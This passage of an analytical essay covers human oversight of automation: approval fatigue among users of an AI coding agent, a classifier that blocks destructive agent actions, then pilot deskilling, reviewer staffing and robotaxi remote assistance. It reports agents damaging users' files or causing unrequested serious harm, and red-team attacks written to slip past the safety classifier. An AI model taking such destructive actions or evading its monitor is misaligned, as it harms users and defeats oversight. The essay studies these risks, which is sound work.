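The same article describes research by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always answer "I don't know". When they saw AI suggestions, which were all deliberately wrong, they chose that option much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

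### Approving what an AI agent does

Programmers who use AI agents now make this kind of decision all day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most requests are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users aren't looking. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a job. People have opinions about plans, and plans come up less often than requests to run a command.

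Anthropic also tested whether people were checking requests. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study may exaggerate how careless people are with their own files, but that doesn't easily explain the decline during a session.

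Many users have stopped answering the requests. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A rule that allows Python programs, for example, allows whatever those programs do.

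*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of damage to users' files, found that the user's review played a part in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, the action had gone ahead under automatic approval, and 31 involved a request that gave the user too little information. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything written in that file. The reports cover only sessions that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval does harm.

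People can supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary.

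Experienced users turn from reviewers into monitors, so the evidence about monitors applies to them. The rise in interruptions is some sign that they are paying attention. However, users often interrupted for reasons unrelated to safety. In 17% of interruptions Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. More automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean more trust, either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

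### What helps, and what it costs

In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on because its bulb had burned out, and did not notice the aircraft slowly descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines later responded to poor monitoring by assigning the job to one pilot, called the pilot monitoring, who makes set callouts.

If two people each missed a quarter of events, and their misses were unrelated, they would both miss the same event only about 6% of the time. Real misses are often related, because the same distraction can occupy both people, as it did on Flight 401. Extra watchers don't always help. Asiana 214 crashed with more than the usual two pilots in the cockpit. A second person also costs a second salary for every hour of operation, and employers naturally give that person other work. In Casner and Schooler's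 simulator, pilots missed more than half of the callouts that came due while they were doing other work.

Planted test cases counter rarity directly by giving people more targets to find. Airport software can insert a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tell the screener that it was a test. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to make searchers less reluctant to report rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice worked when targets were common during the practice and searchers got immediate feedback. The improvement lasted for a time after targets became rare again.

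Planting targets adds work and false alarms, since people who are readier to report a find will also report more finds that aren't there. Suppose 10,000 bags contain one real weapon. To make one bag in ten a target, the airport would have to add about 1,110 bags with planted weapons, giving screeners 11% more bags to examine. If Wolfe's figures carried over, the screeners' miss rate would fall from at least 30% to about 16%. That is doubtful, since screeners may learn to recognise the planted pictures. Planted cases also train people only for threats that somebody has thought of. Measuring how closely people are looking takes far fewer planted cases. The swapped command in Anthropic's study was one, and a single case per person was enough to measure this across a thousand people.

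A reviewer can also record a judgement before seeing the machine's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who judged first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Judging first therefore helps protect people from bad advice, but it also makes them ignore some good advice and takes up time the machine was supposed to save. Sun and colleagues' system did much better when it could send radiologists the AI's opinion with some cases, so hiding the opinion in every case would lose that benefit.

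Forming a view first does little to protect a reviewer who then discusses the case with the machine. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

The 1951 report by Fitts's group recommended that machines watch people, rather than the reverse. Anthropic has moved some way towards this with Claude's auto mode, in which a second program checks each action before Claude takes it and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user about each action.

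This program blocked 937 (89.0%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study, and it did as well late in a session as early. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that it let through, so the program and the testers scored as a team stopped 943. Adding a person who must approve every action therefore raised the share from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it meant interrupting that person all day.

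Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the commands in this test were obviously dangerous. In a tougher trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the program. The program missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. But users chose their own mode, and another AI model did the grading.

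Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who sees three such requests a week may well check each one more carefully than a tester on the fiftieth request of the afternoon, but the study didn't measure that.

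## Keeping human skill when the machine does the routine work

An attentive person can still handle a hard case badly for lack of practice. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose the skills they no longer used. Pilots are a good test of her prediction, because airlines have used capable autopilots for decades and simulators can record exactly how well a person flies without one.

Flying without automation takes at least three skills. Hand control means reading the instruments and moving the controls to keep the aircraft on its path. Tracking means knowing where the aircraft is and what has to happen next. Diagnosis means noticing that an instrument or system is wrong and working out which one.

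### What fades first

Flying skills seem to fade at different speeds. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand surprisingly well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

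Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly but leave much of the work to the automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. A second pilot in the cockpit did whatever they asked but offered no advice.

The pilots' hand control was mostly sound, though only two of the sixteen ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. With both off during an arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 in 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They were weakest when climbing away from an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flown versions of that manoeuvre, they missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32.

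The pilots were much worse at keeping track of the flight. The researchers took away the flight management system and had them navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do but none practised. Fifteen of the sixteen could still tune a beacon, and fifteen could fly to one. But only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum height for the approach. Since the pilots could work the equipment, Casner and colleagues concluded that they had stopped regularly checking where they were and what came next, rather than forgotten the procedure.

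For the diagnosis test, the researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but often did not follow up. Five did not compare a faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, fifteen of the sixteen flew on until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which is the right response, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off thirteen times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest.

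Pilots who reported more stray thoughts during simulator sessions also made more navigation errors and set off the stall warning more often. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by closely following what the automation does, and lose them when their minds wander. That may be right, but the link could also arise because less conscientious pilots both daydream more and navigate worse.

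Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment shows that their tracking and diagnosis were weak but not that either had declined. Three of the sixteen did not recall much early training in diagnosis. An airline might also decide that navigating by radio beacon is no longer worth practicing, but it could hardly decide the same about spotting a false altimeter reading.

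Pilots also forget how the automation works. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA, compared eight pilots who were currently flying, eight who had been away for six to twelve months, and eight away for one to two years. Knowledge of the flight management system, the autopilot and their modes faded most, while basic principles of flight control lasted better. The pilots' ability to gather information, combine it and make rough estimates also declined more than their planning or communication. The groups were small, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some weaknesses were also unrelated to time away, since half of the 24 pilots, spread across the groups, had trouble entering and checking a holding pattern.

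### Recent practice matters more than experience

Pilots' hand-flying skills last better than their mental skills, but they also fade. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a low-fare airline. They flew an approach on one engine in a crosswind, without the autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. An examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but weak. All 66 had just passed their annual licence check in the same simulator.

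The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month predicted performance, while total flying hours did not predict it on any measure. The link was clearest for keeping a steady speed, where recent hand-flown approaches accounted for about a fifth of the variation between pilots. Pilots averaged three such approaches a month, and some had flown none. Losing control of speed can be dangerous, as the crash of Asiana 214 showed. However, pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, so practice may be a result of skill as well as a cause.

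Long-haul pilots offer a better test, because they make few landings whether or not they enjoy hand flying. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours each but had made only three or four landings in the past month, while the first officers had about 3,400 hours and almost 17 landings. The airline assigned nearly all of them to the experiment, which avoided the problem that confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. On an approach flown by hand, seven captains and two first officers went outside the limits for keeping their licence.

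The captains were also twenty years older, flew a much heavier aircraft and had spent their latest simulator sessions mainly on decisions, while the first officers had been practising hand flying. Any of these differences might explain the gap. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) addressed part of this problem by testing 126 randomly chosen captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted performance best, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total hours or time since flight school.

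Pilots are poor judges of their own skill. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone. Meeting the FAA's standard took a 4 on a five-point scale, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General, but the pilots averaged 3.2 on take-offs and 2.4 on holding patterns. Yet 80% had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Lubold and colleagues also found gaps between what pilots thought they had done and what they had done. An organisation therefore can't rely on asking its experts whether they are still in practice.

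### From the simulator to accidents

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found manual handling errors in over 60% of its accident reports, but this is weak evidence that pilots are losing their skills. The group defined handling errors broadly, to include failing to notice that the autopilot had disconnected, failing to watch the speed and mismanaging the automatic throttle. These are failures of attention or understanding more than of dexterity. The figure also includes no comparison with the years before automation.

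Almost every group of airline and manufacturer staff that the working group interviewed said hand-flying skills might be declining. Few could offer direct evidence, because airlines usually do not collect data on those skills. They also disagreed on which skills make up hand flying and how much skill is enough. The simulator studies therefore remain better evidence of a decline than the accident reports or industry opinion, though they can't show how many accidents the decline causes.

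### What aviation did about it

In January 2013 the FAA sent US airlines a safety alert encouraging them to give pilots more chances to fly by hand, in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had not checked whether airlines had done so. Of the nine randomly selected airlines its auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but acknowledged that its pilots rarely if ever flew in such environments.

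Training had similar gaps. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, which pilots do for most of a flight. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. One pilot who conducts official evaluations said that most candidates turn on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. Trainers had also told the working group that the exercises pilots must fly by hand are so familiar and repetitive that they may not reveal a pilot's real skill.

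The FAA had meanwhile written a stricter training rule, published in November 2013, but airlines did not have to comply until 2019. The rule requires pilots to practise several situations by hand in a simulator:

- preventing and recovering from an upset
- flying a departure and an arrival
- flying just above stalling speed
- recovering from a stall
- losing reliable airspeed readings
- recovering from a bounced landing

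The fifth item is what happened to Air France 447. US airlines were required to train pilots for it starting about ten years after that accident. The auditors also asked the FAA to develop measures of how well pilots monitor. The FAA agreed to define a monitoring pilot's duties but refused to base training on such measures.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) states that every pilot must be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities for pilots to do so on ordinary flights. This guidance is advisory, so airlines may ignore it.

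There is little evidence that any of this worked. Regular simulator checks did not prevent the weaknesses that researchers measured. Ebbatson's pilots had just passed one, and the pilots in Haslbeck and colleagues' study had four simulator sessions a year. The link between recent practice and performance suggests that hand flying on ordinary flights would help, but it comes from comparing pilots who already differed. A proper test would assign some pilots to extra hand flying and others to their usual routine, then compare them a year later.

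Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes answers from just over twenty airlines. About 30% admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots fly by hand. All the European airlines said their pilots practise hand flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights, but some respondents said that many airlines discourage or forbid it with passengers aboard. They also described pilots who avoid hand flying because airlines record flight data, which may show when a pilot strays outside the set limits. These records could help airlines detect a loss of skill, but keeping them also discourages the practice that might prevent it.

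Halldale also reports that at one airline 25% to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Without earlier data from that airline, nobody can tell whether this is new. In June 2025 the European regulator advised pilots to assess the risks before flying by hand. In October 2026 Mohan Ranganathan, a former Boeing instructor, told The New Indian Express (*Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills*, 2026) that pilots were gradually losing their manual skills. He recalled an American safety official making the same complaint about fifteen years earlier.

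### Doctors who work with AI

People who review separate cases might lose less skill than pilots do, because their work requires nothing like hand flying and gives them time to think. But finding something small in a picture is also a skill, and one study of doctors suggests that it can weaken quickly.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge one another partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the doctors used it on some days and not on others.

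The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

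This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the detection rate. The doctors' workload rose from 795 of these examinations in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, counting those done with the software, and hurried or tired doctors would find less. The second group of patients may also have been healthier in ways that age and sex do not capture.

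Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate in examinations that did use the software was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. The gap is small enough to be chance. But the software helps doctors find adenomas, so if the drop is real, something about the second period may have reduced detection in every kind of examination, or the doctors may have become worse and the software only partly made up for it. The data can't separate these explanations.

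Three months is also very little time for an expert to lose a skill that took years to build. If the effect is real, it may be closer to a change of habit, with doctors who are used to waiting for a marker on the screen searching less actively when there is none. That would matter just as much to the patient but might be much easier to reverse. It would also fit the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator, who could still work the radio beacons but had stopped keeping track of where they were. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, then test both groups without it at intervals.

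### Where new experts come from

All the people in these studies learned their skills before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand control assumes good initial training and may not hold if airlines teach less hand flying in future. Teaching the skill to someone new is harder than preserving it in an experienced person.

Beginners normally learn by handling many routine cases under supervision, where their mistakes do little harm, and gradually move on to harder ones. A hybrid decision system gives those routine cases to the machine. Suppose a clinic reads 20,000 scans a year and a trainee must read 5,000 under supervision before working alone. The clinic has enough scans to train four people a year. If software settles 85% of the scans, 3,000 remain, which is not enough for one trainee, and they are the ones that were hardest for the software.

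Trainees who see only hard cases can't learn what a normal scan looks like or how much normal scans vary. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues showed that the mix of cases also affects people's judgement. Someone trained only on referrals might see disease in healthy scans when the software breaks down and they have to read the ordinary cases too.

The shortage would also take years to appear. The clinic can use software this year and still have all its experienced radiologists, and will notice the missing trainees only when those radiologists retire. Each clinic can hope to hire people trained elsewhere, so the one that pays for training may not benefit. Employers are therefore unlikely to solve the problem individually.

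Aviation partly avoids this problem because pilots still normally land by hand. In the study by Haslbeck and colleagues, short-haul first officers only four or five years out of flight school flew more accurately than captains with more than four times their hours. Frequent short flights seem to work as an apprenticeship. But the working group heard concerns that pilots who have not yet developed their hand-flying skills may get too few chances to do so. Halldale's respondents also said that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, possibly because nervous beginners have the most reason to leave the autopilot on.

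The same could happen in a court that followed Wu's advice. If software handled the routine motions, new judges and their clerks would have fewer simple disputes to learn on. Wu wants to free judges' time for the cases that need them, but this works only if people still learn to be good judges.

### Ways to keep the skill, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to reserve some routine cases for people. Suppose the machine settles 9,000 of 10,000 cases, with an error rate of 2%, and refers the other 1,000 to reviewers. The organisation also gives the reviewers a random 5% of the 9,000, or 450 cases, to decide in place of the machine. With the costs used earlier, 5 for a review and 100 for an error, the extra reviews cost 2,250. If the reviewers err on 3% of these cases, they make about four or five more errors than the machine would, which brings the total to about 2,700. The reviewers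 also have 45% more work.

The routine cases that people handle for practice can also serve as the random audit that catches the machine's confident errors, as long as the reviewer answers before seeing the machine's answer. Comparing the two answers would catch some of the reviewer's mistakes too. A trainee could take many of these cases under supervision.

It is unclear how many cases people must handle unaided to keep their skill. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors worked without it in 648 of their 1,382 examinations, nearly half, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the software caused that decline, then even that much unaided work does not fully protect skill. In flying, airlines can reserve only some of the work for pilots, because the rules require the autopilot at cruising height, and the precise satellite-guided routes that airports increasingly use leave less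 room for hand flying.

Simulation lets people practise without risk, including for failures that most of them will never meet at work. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on retaining skills, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real. But a full flight simulator is expensive, and pilots come to know the exercises that instructors choose, so practice there transfers poorly to surprises. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey that Halldale describes, called simulators "very forgiving" and said that pilots build confidence in real flight.

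Simulation is much cheaper and more realistic for reviewers than for pilots. An old X-ray is the same picture whether a radiologist reads it for practice or for a patient. A hospital can draw practice cases from its archive, choose the mix, include routine ones for trainees, and tell radiologists straight away what a later biopsy showed, which they seldom learn so quickly in ordinary work. The practice mainly takes up radiologists' time, though old cases also have to be replaced as equipment and diseases change. Radiologists may also try less hard when they know that no patient is waiting.

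Rotation moves people between jobs with more and less automation. *Flying the Needles* recommends letting long-haul pilots also fly on short-haul fleets, or move between the two more often. The airline then has to keep those pilots qualified on more than one type of aircraft, which takes them away from paid flying. A hospital could rotate radiologists through a clinic that does not use the software. Its patients would lose whatever benefit the software brings, and that loss becomes harder to justify as the software improves.

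Casner and colleagues suggest asking people to follow the machine's work more actively, the remedy that requires the fewest resources. But they doubt whether people can do this, because it is hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

An organisation can also reasonably let a skill lapse if the task can wait until the machine works again, or if a second, independent machine can take over, as Emergency Autoland does in a light aircraft. But a backup that shares the first machine's design or data may fail with it, and once the last people with the skill have retired, restoring it could take as long as training the first of their successors.

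## How many people are needed, and what happens when hard cases surge

Even when people are attentive and well practised, there can be too few of them to handle the hard cases. Each airliner has its own two qualified pilots, so when something goes wrong on board, the people who must deal with it are already there, and trouble on another flight doesn't take them away. The drawback is that for many hours neither pilot has much to do.

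Organisations that sort separate cases build hybrid decision systems largely to avoid that cost. A few reviewers cover thousands of decisions and spend nearly the whole shift on cases that need a person. This is efficient as long as the number of hard cases stays close to the number planned for.

### The staffing sum

Suppose software handles 100,000 cases a day and refers 5% of them, or 5,000, to reviewers. At six minutes each, that is 500 hours of work. If a reviewer spends six hours of each shift on cases, the organisation needs 84 reviewers on duty each day.

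If cases arrive every day of the year and each reviewer works 230 days, keeping 84 on duty requires employing about 133 people. Reviewers also need time to audit a random sample of the cases the software settles, which catches its confident errors and keeps them in practice. Auditing 1% of the 95,000 settled cases takes another 95 hours a day, or 16 more reviewers on duty. Auditing 5% takes 475 hours, which nearly doubles the number on duty.

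Suppose the referral rate doubles to 10%. The software still settles nine cases in ten, but the referrals now need 1,000 hours of work a day, and the 84 reviewers can supply only 504. That leaves 496 hours of work, or nearly 5,000 cases, unfinished after one day. If the rate drops back to 5% the next morning, the reviewers have only four spare hours a day between them and would need 124 days to clear the backlog.

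### Why a busy reviewer means a long wait

Cases also wait on ordinary days, because they don't arrive at regular intervals. Take a single reviewer who needs six minutes per case on average, with cases arriving at random. The load is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases fill. The standard formula for such a queue gives

average wait = 6 minutes × load ÷ (1 − load)

At 80% load the average wait is 24 minutes, and at 95% it is 114 minutes, so 19% more cases make the wait almost five times as long. The wait grows this much because a reviewer can't use quiet periods to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. The queue left by a busy period shrinks only in spare time, and at 95% load the reviewer has three spare minutes an hour.

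The formula gives a long-run average and assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would still climb steeply as the load approached 100%. A manager who gives reviewers more work because they are idle for a fifth of the day may therefore be removing the spare time that keeps the queue short.

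Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits. With ten reviewers taking cases from one queue at 95% load, the average wait is about ten minutes, because all ten are rarely busy with long cases at the same time. A large centre can therefore keep its reviewers busier than a small clinic can without longer waits. But the benefit depends on any reviewer being able to take any case. If only two moderators read Tagalog, only those two can share the queue of Tagalog posts.

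### Why hard cases arrive together

These calculations treat the cases as independent. If each of the 100,000 cases separately had a 5% chance of referral, the daily total would stay between about 4,800 and 5,200 on nearly every day, and three or four extra reviewers would cover the busiest days. The total would practically never double by chance.

When the rate of hard cases doubles, something has affected many cases at once. A news event may fill a platform with names and phrases absent from the software's training data, or a hospital may install a scanner whose images look slightly different. Because one program handles every case, anything that lowers its confidence in one case can lower it in thousands of others within the hour, whereas a hundred clerks would not all be puzzled by the same thing at the same time.

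### Robotaxis in a power cut

Robotaxis have already had this problem on city streets. No one is at the wheel, but remote staff help when the software is stuck or has low confidence in what to do next. Waymo, the largest American operator, explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants do not watch the cars. The software sends them questions and may use or reject their answers. The assistants are reviewers rather than monitors, even though driving is a running task, because a car can usually stop and wait for them.

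In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Staffing the cars like airliners, with two people per vehicle, would take 6,000. The cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so the average ride can use at most about a minute and three quarters of an assistant's time.

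Outsiders can't tell how much of that time the cars use. The office of Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Anyone judging whether 70 people are enough on a bad day first needs to know this figure, the referral rate. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey was asking the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

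Fewer remote staff can handle some problems than others. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and only its US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes, could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

Remote reviewers make mistakes too. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant, although every company told Markey's office that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the robotaxi and the assistant are acceptably safe together.

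On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left nearly 130,000 people without electricity and traffic signals dark across about a third of the city, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

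The staff could probably have handled the day's total number of requests. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a one-minute question, answering them all would have taken 117 hours, and 70 people on duty at all times supply 1,680 hours in a day. The delays more likely came from requests arriving in bunches and from extra requests by cars caught in the jam. Waymo's account omits the number of requests and the length of the delays, so the staff shortfall can't be calculated.

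A stopped car can also create new hard cases by blocking the cars behind it. A legal scholar writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that day. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if the assistants handle each car separately.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing referrals. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars, and it is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark signals "more decisively". This makes sense if the software handles those junctions well, though it reduces delay at some risk of error. It also addresses only power cuts, the cause of the last surge. On 4 July 2026 more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks, and several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes. Some reportedly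 ran out of battery, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them.

Both events alarmed city officials. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that in a major emergency, the same stalled cars could have blocked fire engines and ambulances. He asked the state to make companies keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, change routes in real time during emergencies, share live data with the city, and prove in tests that their cars can cope with large events (see also ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, Pho reported on proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

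### One pilot in cruise

Some aircraft manufacturers also want fewer pilots per airliner. Long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest. Under the manufacturers' proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone in cruise for two hours or more while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots on board. The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for this if airlines add new systems, procedures and training. European rules now require two pilots in every jet airliner, though one may nap for up to 45 minutes.

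The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a large survey of pilots, interviews with manufacturers, earlier research and two simulator experiments.

A pilot left alone may fall asleep or become ill. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. In an older study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could do this as well as a colleague. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, but would probably notice a problem later than a colleague in the next seat, and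 many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

The sleeping pilot can't help immediately. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, according to earlier research, and during that time the pilot should not fly or make decisions. Participants said a fixed recovery period was unrealistic in an emergency, especially if the sleeper was the captain. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves people only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeper would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

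Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions either. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and nobody caught the mistake until the other pilot returned. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the lone pilot must stay strapped in for the proposed periods of 120 to 150 minutes, and healthy pilots average a little over two hours between visits.

Some results were reassuring. The lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just ended a single-pilot period early. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part.

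Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that the idea is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems for detecting illness or briefing a pilot who has just woken, so nobody could test those systems. The researchers also expected little financial benefit unless regulators allowed longer duty periods, and found no sign that regulators would.

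American data from 1980 to 1989 suggest how much a second pilot matters. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and in every case the other pilot recovered the aircraft. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. Those aircraft were smaller and had much less automation than a modern airliner, so the comparison probably overstates the danger of flying with one pilot today.

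The unions want to keep two pilots in the cockpit. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper for the United Nations aviation agency, the international federations of airline pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) call the risks intolerable and say the motive is economic. They add that new pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones for the whole flight. Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, just as manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but the study supports most of the unions' specific safety concerns.

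Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA paused the work after the study. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that would monitor the crew's alertness and reduce their workload, and to prove its benefits on flights with two pilots first. That way, passengers would not depend on the new systems while the evidence was still being gathered.

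### Tired reviewers

The staffing calculation also assumes that a reviewer gives the sixtieth case of the day the same quality of attention as the first. Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time of day*, examined test readings of mammograms by 197 radiologists. Specificity, the share of healthy images correctly called healthy, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 in the morning and 71.70% between 10 and noon. At those rates, radiologists would wrongly flag about 173 of every 1,000 healthy images in the earlier period and 283 in the later one. The share of cancers they found did not change detectably.

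Tiredness may not be the cause. Specificity was back up to 81.39% between 2 and 4 p.m., then fell to 73.95% after 4. The researchers did not measure fatigue, and the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging quotes their suggestion that radiologists became more cautious late in the morning and flagged anything doubtful. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to different hours, and a third of the test images showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

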